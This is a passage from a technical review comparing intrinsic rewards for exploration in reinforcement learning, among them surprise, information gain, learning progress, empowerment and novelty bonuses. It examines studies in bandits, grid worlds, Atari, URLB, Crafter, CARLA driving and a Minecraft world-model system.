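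Surprise and information gain nevertheless had a correlation of at least 0.87 during learning. Gruaz and colleagues calculated it along the path of an agent that moved at random, so neither reward affected where the agent went. Both rewards are high when an action is new and low once it is predictable, and these large changes account for most of the correlation. But an agent's behaviour depends on which of its current options gives more reward. Late in learning, a step in the stochastic room still gives about two bits of surprise but almost no information gain. Experiments that try to tell the two signals apart in people or animals therefore need to focus on the transitions where they differ.

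These results assume agents with perfect memory and nearly exact planning. Gruaz and colleagues point out that people seem to rely much less on planning in complex environments, and they leave open whether the rankings would hold for agents with limited memory or no model to plan with. They also tuned the agents' randomness on only the first 500 steps, which may have favoured rewards that work quickly. The six rewards they compared did not include learning progress.

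### Parallel learners in a bandit task

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) did include learning progress among its 14 rewards, but in an even simpler setting, a bandit task. The task has only one state, so the agent chooses actions without having to plan. Each action reveals a number from one source, and a separate learner for each source predicts that source's average. The agent's goal is to make all the learners accurate.

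The first task had four sources. One was constant, two were noisy with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and one drifted at random. A good agent would quickly finish with the constant source, take longer to learn the averages of the noisy ones, and then spend most of its time on the drifting source, where it always needs new data.

Each learner moves its prediction a fraction α of the way towards each new number. One of the simplest rewards, weight change, is the size of that movement, or α times the prediction error. If α is the same for every source, this reward favours noise for the same reason that same-sample progress does. Linke and colleagues therefore also tried Autostep, which adjusts α separately for each learner. It raises α when successive errors have the same sign, which suggests that the prediction is lagging behind, and lowers it when the sign keeps changing, which suggests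 noise. They call learners that regulate themselves this way "introspective".

The next table shows the average weight change per step if the agent samples a source continuously. The second row is for the case where Autostep has lowered α to 0.01 for the noisy source and raised it to 0.5, its upper limit, for the drifting one.

| | Noisy source | Drifting source |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 for both | 0.082 | 0.058 |
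| α adjusted for each | 0.008 | 0.146 |

Adjusting α reverses the agent's preference without changing the reward formula. In the experiments too, both weight change and Bayesian surprise, an approximation of information gain, drew the agent to the noisy sources when α was fixed but led to sensible choices with Autostep. Weight change produced the lowest overall error, 0.108, compared with 0.292 for squared prediction error. Several other rewards came close to 0.108, so this first task does not clearly show which reward is best.

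Linke and colleagues conclude that designers who reward the amount of learning should improve the learners and keep the reward simple. Some rewards based on averaged errors or on the variance of predictions worked with a fixed α, but only after careful tuning, and the predictions were not always good even when the agent chose sensibly. In a second task, where the sources swapped roles partway through, one of these rewards made the agent favour the right sources when α was very small. However, the learners were then so slow that the error was 1.376, compared with 0.313 for a larger α.

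Learning progress mostly did badly. The main version rewarded the absolute difference between the average squared errors in two time windows. With a fixed α, it worked for only one of twelve combinations of window settings, and with Autostep it worked for none. The drifting source makes this a hard test, because once a learner keeps pace with the drift, its error stays roughly constant. There is then almost no progress to reward, even though the learner constantly needs new data. Learning progress might do better where the agent can finish learning something.

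The last task had eight sources, including one whose average occasionally jumped by about ten. Weight change with Autostep clearly beat random choice and every other reward. Bayesian surprise did worse than random choice because the agent sampled the jumping source almost all the time. Linke and colleagues had approximated Bayesian surprise using a bell curve with a slowly changing variance, which fits sudden jumps poorly.

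### Learning progress with a nearly ideal learner

Elmoznino and colleagues tested learning progress on problems an agent can finish learning. Their predictor is a sequence model trained in advance on many randomly explored worlds of the same kind. Its weights then stay fixed, so it learns about a new world "in context", by taking the observations so far as input. Its predictions come close to those of an ideal Bayesian learner.

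The comparison was between surprisal and two kinds of learning progress: same-sample progress and a new reward that measures how much an observation improves the model's predictions of everything later in the episode. To calculate the new reward, the model predicts the later observations twice, once with the observation in its input and once with it hidden.

Elmoznino and colleagues proved that expected information gain lies between these two rewards in experiments where each result depends only on the chosen action and the unknown facts. The range can be wide. For the coin in the two-switch example, same-sample progress after eight presses is 0.126 bits and expected information gain is 0.069 bits. The new reward, averaged over the values of θ that the agent considers possible, is only 0.006 bits if one more press follows, but it approaches 0.069 bits as the number of later presses grows.

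The tests used three small problems:

- The agent had to learn an unknown function by choosing where to measure it. Some areas gave much noisier measurements than others.
- In the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, it had to work out a hidden sequence of colours. In a noisy version, one colour changed at random whenever the agent used it in a guess.
- In Alchemy, it had to discover how potions transform stones. In a noisy version, one type of stone gave random results.

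Without noise, rewarding surprisal worked about as well in *Mastermind* as training directly for the task, and it also worked well in Alchemy. With noise, it did worse than random choice in all three problems. In the function problem, the agent's reward kept rising during training while what it learned became less useful. Both kinds of learning progress still did well, but neither was best in every case.

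Same-sample progress succeeded here, but in Bhaskara and Wang's grid it left the model less accurate than random walking did. The learner may explain the difference, because a nearly Bayesian learner reacts less and less to noise. This fits what Linke and colleagues found with Autostep. However, the agent could choose any experiment at any time in these three problems, so they don't show how learning progress would do in a maze with sinks and corridors.

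### Policies that maximise the reward exactly

Even in a small world, an agent may fail to find the policy that earns the most intrinsic reward. Viteri and colleagues avoided this problem by working out the best policies mathematically. On their alarm machine, the agent can start by inspecting the alarm, which permanently turns off a display with random colours. The first observation has a surprisal of two bits whether or not the agent inspects, but only the display keeps producing surprise afterwards. With any discount factor below 1, every policy that maximises surprisal therefore skips inspection. Maximising empowerment also leads the agent to skip inspection, because its buttons control the digit on the display.

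An agent that maximises discounted information gain always inspects, but only because inspection gives it the information sooner. Without discounting, every policy earns a total of two bits over an endless run. An agent that skips inspection can keep listening for the alarm and grows more confident that it will never ring as the silence continues. However, it can never rule out a later ring, whereas inspection would have told it immediately whether the alarm would ring.

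The agent's preference also depends on how it measures changes in its beliefs. In another example, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time but never the fourth. Information gain is four bits for the first action and three for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, the first action yields 1.875, while the second yields 1 at each of its three steps, for a total of 3. The agent then prefers the second action, even though it learns less, because the three smaller changes add up to more reward than the single large one.

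### Lava, ice and learned features

In the small worlds described so far, the designers decided what counts as a state. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares an agent that is given a table of states with one that has to learn its own. Both explore a grid containing walls, lava that kills the agent, and ice that makes it slip at random. The paper tests novelty, information gain, empowerment, and combinations of the last two.

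The agent with the table explored most thoroughly when seeking information gain, but it often slid off the ice into the lava. With empowerment alone, it stayed where it started and never died. With the sum of the two, it explored most of the grid and found more states per death. The deaths are not surprising, because information gain penalizes dying only through the exploration the agent misses. The ice should attract the agent less as its counts grow, so runs longer than the 10,000 steps used here might give different results. Each agent had only five runs.

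The second agent used DreamerV3, a system that learns a compressed hidden state from images and predicts how it will change. With this agent, rewarding novelty led to much less varied experience. As the network trained, its description of familiar places kept changing slightly, so the agent could earn novelty rewards without going anywhere new. This can't happen with a fixed table, so tests in small worlds may make novelty look better than it would be with learned features.

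Information gain also did poorly in a harmless world with randomly moving walls. The agent saw varied images but rarely reached the goal, because it concentrated on the walls. Mantiuk and colleagues take this as evidence that, in practice, information gain often fails to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. But their DreamerV3 agent's reward was surprise about a hidden state, which can keep rewarding random movements even after the agent has learned their probabilities. The result is strong evidence against this substitute for information gain, but not against information gain itself.

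Mantiuk and colleagues then gave the DreamerV3 agents a task in new worlds similar to those they had explored. Agents trained with novelty or information gain did best in predictable worlds, while agents trained with empowerment did better in random ones. In random worlds, the agent had to keep moving to stay in control, so empowerment no longer kept it in a safe corner. Combining empowerment with information gain generally worked at least as well as either reward alone, though the advantage was smaller than for the agent with a table.

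## Comparisons in games, physics simulators and computer environments

In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid, an agent rewarded for novelty explored badly once it had to learn its own description of the states. In video games and robot simulations, the agent sees images, uses neural networks instead of tables and exact plans, and can take thousands of steps to complete a task. Under these conditions the ranking of the rewards often changes, and switching from exact positions to images can be enough to reverse it. The large comparisons include prediction error, ensemble disagreement and several kinds of novelty, but none includes learning progress.

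### Sixty Atari games with one learner

By 2019, researchers were judging exploration bonuses mainly by their scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*. These scores were hard to compare because the agents also differed in learning algorithm and training time. RND trained on 1.97 billion frames, while an early agent with another bonus, pseudo-counts, trained on 100 million. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) therefore tested each bonus with the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. They trained it for 200 million frames with each bonus and averaged the results of five runs.

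One study compared ICM, RND and pseudo-counts with two methods that use no bonus. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action a small share of the time. NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights.

A pseudo-count estimates how often the agent has seen a screen when no two screens are exactly alike. A density model, which learns how common different screens are, gives the screen a probability ρ. After one more round of training on that screen, it would give the probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is the number of earlier visits that would explain this increase if the model were simply counting:

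N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If training on a screen raises the density model's probability for it from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count N̂ is 1.94 and the bonus, 1/√N̂, is 0.72. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is 196 and the bonus is 0.07. The calculation starts from same-sample progress, log ρ′ − log ρ, which is the model's improvement on the screen it has just trained on. But the result measures novelty, because the model describes which screens occur and not what an action will do.

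On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND averaged close to 5,000 points, about the same as two versions of the older pseudo-count method. ICM scored only slightly higher than the two methods without a bonus. Taïga and colleagues suggest that recent gains on this game may come more from better learning algorithms than from better exploration.

The bonuses did no better than ε-greedy exploration on six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore: *Gravitar*, *Private Eye*, *Venture*, *Solaris*, *Pitfall!* and *Freeway*. On *Gravitar*, ε-greedy exploration was clearly ahead. These games had been classed as hard because an older agent could not score well with random exploration, and Rainbow is a stronger learner. There was still room for a bonus to help. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues,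 2019), notes that scores on most of the hard games were well below human level.

Across all 60 games, each bonus raised the score on a few games and lowered it by a similar amount on others. The gains were not concentrated in the hard games, where they might have justified the losses. In a set of five mostly easy games, one version of pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy exploration on every game except *Seaquest*, while RND and ICM matched ε-greedy. NoisyNets gave the most consistent improvement, although it did poorly on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

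Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations. The first was tuning, since they had chosen the bonuses' settings on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires a lot of exploration. Retuning RND and pseudo-counts on five other games increased the advantage of pseudo-counts over ε-greedy exploration on *Seaquest* from 120% to 140%, but did not change the overall result. The second was training time, but extending training on the hard games to a billion frames did not help any of the methods.

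Burda and colleagues had combined RND's bonus with other techniques that proved critical to their final score. Taïga and colleagues left these out, so their study is a fairer test of the bonus than of RND as a whole. They point out that the same techniques might help the other bonuses too.

### Tuning, luck and noise

Choosing settings by their scores can make a method look better than it is. Suppose ten settings of a bonus are equally good, and the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 2,000 points. An average of five runs then has a standard error of about 894 points, and the best of the ten averages will typically be about 1,380 points too high. A designer who reports that average, instead of running the chosen setting again and reporting the new scores, will typically overstate how well the bonus works. This favors a bonus with many settings to try over a method with none.

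RND and pseudo-counts still did much better than ε-greedy exploration on *Montezuma's Revenge* after Taïga and colleagues had tuned them on other games, so luck does not explain their whole advantage. But scores on this game vary widely between runs because points come in large steps, so five runs are too few to rank the two methods against each other.

The Atari games also had some randomness, with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action each time the game read the controller. There are therefore 0.81 bits of entropy in whether a switch to a different button takes effect. An agent can produce this mild noise almost anywhere by constantly switching buttons, and avoid it by holding one. This may be one reason why ICM, the only bonus in the study that depended on predicting what an action would do, gained so little on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

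When a game has stronger noise, researchers have usually added it to test their own remedy. Hou and colleagues did this in their Atari experiments, using 128 seeds, so their results depend much less on chance than those from Taïga and colleagues' five runs. Such tests show how well a method handles noise its designers chose, but not how often an agent would meet that noise in an unaltered game.

### Exploring first and learning the task later

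The Atari agents had a task from the start, so a poor score could mean that the bonus explored badly or that it distracted the agent. The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which Laskin, Yarats and colleagues introduced in *URLB* (2021), separates exploration from the task:

1. The agent controls a simulated body for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward.
2. It then receives a task reward and trains for another 100,000 steps, starting from the policy it has already learned.
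3. Its score counts relative to that of an agent that trained on the task alone for 2 million steps.

The benchmark has four tasks for each of three bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. Laskin and colleagues tested eight intrinsic rewards, using the same learning algorithm and ten seeds for each. Three were ICM, disagreement among five forward models, and RND. Two others rewarded the agent for visiting many different states, and the last three rewarded it for learning skills that an observer could tell apart. Some of the researchers had invented rewards in the last two groups, but none had an obvious stake in the ranking of ICM, disagreement and RND.

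No method came close to a full score on most tasks. The best method reached 40–70% of the reference score, and agents that learned from images usually did 20–50% worse than agents that received exact positions and speeds. The table shows average scores on the four-legged robot's tasks after 2 million steps of exploration, out of a maximum of about 1,000.

| Reward during exploration | Exact positions and speeds | Images |
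|---|---|---|
| No exploration phase | 254 | 224 |
| ICM | 203 | 325 |
| Disagreement | 673 | 197 |
| RND | 671 | 381 |

The ranking of ICM and disagreement depended on the input. With exact positions, disagreement more than doubled the score, while ICM was no better than skipping exploration. With images, ICM helped but disagreement did not. The standard errors are too small for chance to explain either difference. Disagreement can still work with images, since it beat both ICM and RND on all four tasks with the two-legged walker.

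These scores also contradict Laskin and colleagues' own conclusion that ICM is the leading method for images. After 2 million steps, ICM scored lower than disagreement on every walker task and lower than RND on every task for the four-legged robot.

A longer exploration phase did not reliably help either. Laskin and colleagues grouped the rewards into three families and found that performance stayed the same or fell with more exploration in 9 of 18 comparisons. With exact positions, disagreement's score for making the four-legged robot jump rose from 261 after 100,000 steps to 668 after 2 million, while its score for making the walker walk fell from 911 to 782.

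Part of the explanation may be what the agent keeps after the first phase. The second phase starts from the policy, the value estimates and the network that processes images, but not from the forward model or the stored experience. The agent therefore loses the forward model that ICM and disagreement rewarded it for improving, and keeps a policy trained to seek out prediction errors or disagreement. Such a policy may be a poor starting point for learning to walk.

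Later work fits this explanation. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores from images with an agent that learns a world model before it receives a task. Plan2Explore had already shown that an agent can learn new tasks inside a model it built while exploring. The 2022 paper also criticises the benchmark for using almost the same environment for exploration and for the later tasks, which makes it easier for a world model to succeed. In a separate test with altered physics and visuals, exploring first still helped.

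The benchmark's simulated physics is deterministic, so its results provide little evidence about how the methods handle noise. Laskin and colleagues describe disagreement as immune to the noisy-TV problem and ICM as vulnerable to it, but random outcomes do not explain the difference between the two columns of the table.

### People and agents in Crafter

These tests measure how useful exploration is for tasks that researchers have chosen. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead compared agents with people who had no stated goal. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played Crafter for up to 20 minutes without seeing a score. Progress meant reaching achievements such as collecting wood, building a pickaxe and mining coal, many of which depend on earlier ones.

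Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities from the record of each player's actions. To make states comparable, they reduced each state to what the player was facing and carrying, and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. They left out movement and looked only at attempts to affect the world.

**Entropy** measured how evenly the player's experience was spread over these simplified states.

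**Information gain** was calculated from the number of times a player had tried each action in each state. N tries gave log(1 + N) of information, so the Nth try added log[(N + 1)/N]. Lidayan and colleagues divided the total gained in each episode by the number of actions and averaged the result over episodes.

**Empowerment** measured how much the player's choice of action could determine the next state. Lidayan and colleagues estimated this from the outcomes the player had seen, treated the outcomes of untried actions as uniformly random, and added up the values for all states.

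The second measure is only a stand-in for information gain, because it ignores what the player saw. In the example of the two switches, the ninth press would add 0.152 bits for either the lamp or the coin, while the exact expected gains are 0.061 and 0.069 bits. Pressing a switch connected to nothing would also add 0.152 bits. The measure mostly reflects how widely a player spreads their attempts. Trying ten actions once each in a single episode gives an average of 1 bit per attempt, while trying each of them ten times gives 0.35.

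Adults who made more progress had higher values on all three measures. Among children, progress was associated with entropy and empowerment but not clearly with information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children may have a weaker sense of which actions will work. Children try as many things as adults do, but more of their attempts have no effect, and the count-based measure gives these attempts full credit.

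The link between information gain and adults' progress seems fragile. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gave the same formula and the same numbers of participants but reported no significant link between information gain and human progress. Both versions report the results for entropy and empowerment.

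But those two results depend partly on how the researchers defined a state. A state includes what the player is carrying, so a player who builds a pickaxe enters a new state. This tends to raise entropy, and it adds a state to the sum for empowerment. Some correlation with achievements would therefore appear even if players cared about neither quantity. Small samples can also inflate estimates of empowerment. If a player has tried two actions once each and seen different results, the estimate treats both results as certain, even if they were random.

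Lidayan and colleagues found that entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. They suggest that a designer might reward entropy early and empowerment later. But the two curves would differ in shape even if motivation did not change. Doubling the number of equally visited states adds only one bit to entropy, but it doubles total empowerment if each new state offers as much control as the old ones.

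### What the agents in Crafter did

Lidayan and colleagues also trained agents for a million steps each, with 13 seeds per type. One type received NovelD's reward, which uses RND to measure novelty and is highest where the agent crosses from familiar states into new ones. Another received the reward from Active Pre-Training (APT), which encourages the agent to visit states unlike those it has already seen. A third was rewarded for the achievements themselves, and a fourth acted at random.

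The agents rewarded for achievements did best on most measures, as expected, and the random agents did worst on almost all. NovelD beat APT on four of the five measures of progress and matched the children on all except the area of the map covered. Adults beat both curious agents on every measure after an average of about 2,700 actions. The people had a lifetime of experience, and most had played *Minecraft*, although having played it made little difference to their progress.

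APT's reward was meant to increase entropy, yet its agents had lower entropy than the other trained agents. This is probably because the reward was based on the contents of every visible cell, while entropy was measured on simplified states. A slightly different arrangement of trees could count as a new state for the reward but make no difference to the measured entropy. Lidayan and colleagues compare this to the noisy-TV problem, although the trees need not be random. The agent spent its time on variety that had little to do with progress, much like a simulated swimmer that keeps twitching its joints.

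The comparison does not rank the three signals that use a forward model. Lidayan and colleagues describe NovelD as rewarding information gain, but it relies on RND, whose predictor is not a forward model, so this report classes NovelD as a novelty bonus. They also did not train an agent to seek empowerment, because doing so would have required too much computation. The finding that empowerment accompanies human progress is therefore not evidence that an agent rewarded for empowerment would explore well. Agents rewarded this way did badly in all of Gruaz and colleagues' small worlds.

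### Disagreement as practice for driving

More recent projects use intrinsic rewards to collect training data for large world models. In *InDRiVE* (2025), Khanzada and Kwon trained a simulated car to explore CARLA, a traffic simulator, before it had any driving task. The car learned a DreamerV3-type world model, and its reward was the variance among several small networks' predictions, as in Plan2Explore. They then rewarded the car for staying in its lane or avoiding collisions, and tested it both without further data collection and after a little more practice.

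The paper reports higher success rates and fewer driving errors than with DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, in both familiar and new surroundings and with far fewer training steps. These results support the idea that exploration can prepare a world model for several tasks. They are weaker evidence for disagreement in particular, because DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 learned from task rewards. Comparison with an agent that explored using RND or prediction error would have tested disagreement more directly.

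Exploration also depended on more than curiosity. Khanzada and Kwon subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the car steered too sharply, to encourage smooth driving. They also ended driving episodes when the car collided, left the road or drove in the wrong direction. If exploration episodes ended in the same way, the agent had another reason to drive well. Disagreement is never negative, so an agent that crashes loses all the disagreement reward it could still have earned. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward, that loss equals about 100 steps of reward. Burda and colleagues had removed the end-of-episode signal from most of their tests for this reason, and Laskin and colleagues used episodes of fixed length.

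The input also made noise less of a problem. Instead of camera pictures, the car received images in which each pixel showed only the type of object, such as road, vehicle or building. A forward model therefore did not have to predict changes in light and surface texture. What other drivers will do remains uncertain, and a variance reward is higher in these situations until the networks agree on the average outcome. On a real road, the agent would need a vision system that supplied equally clean images, and it could not crash to learn about collisions.

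### An agent that looks for a model's mistakes

Prediction error has also returned in something close to its original form. Odyssey, a company that builds world models, described a system called PROWL in *Introducing PROWL* (Hawke, 2026). The world model generates video of *Minecraft* in response to a player's controls. An agent plays the real game and receives a reward for finding situations in which the model fails, for example by distorting a shape or ignoring a command. The training then works as a loop:

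1. The world model starts with training on recordings of human play.
2. The agent searches for sequences that the model predicts badly.
3. The system stores these sequences and gives priority to failures that the model has not yet overcome.
4. The world model trains on them, and the agent has to find harder ones.

Schmidhuber's first curious agent had the same structure, but Odyssey's purpose is different. Most of the methods described so far use a model's errors to help an agent explore, whereas Odyssey uses the agent to improve the model, which is its intended product. It would not matter if the agent ignored every task, as long as its discoveries improved the model.

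PROWL also requires the agent to stay close to realistic play while it searches for errors. Otherwise the agent could expose failures with strange sequences of commands that no player would use. This constraint partly addresses the problem of worthless detail, since it keeps the search near situations that matter to users. It also restricts exploration, so a designer has to decide how far from human behaviour the agent may go.

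In one of Hawke's examples, the agent discovered a quick 180-degree turn followed by a dash, which did not appear in the human recordings. The original model's picture broke down halfway through the turn, while the retrained model rendered it correctly. Hawke also describes steadier objects, more realistic waterfalls and more accurate responses to the controls in the retrained model. These examples show that the agent found real gaps in the training data. But the original model had trained only on human play, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of searching for failures from the benefit of more data. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on the same amount of extra play from an agent that explored at random.

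Noise could be a problem in the store of failures as well as in the agent's reward. *Minecraft* contains events that the controls do not determine, such as animals wandering. If the system measures failure by total error, a sequence with an unpredictable animal will never count as solved and will keep its high priority while learnable failures fall in priority. Ranking sequences by reducible error would avoid this, but the system would have to estimate the noise floor for every sequence it stored.
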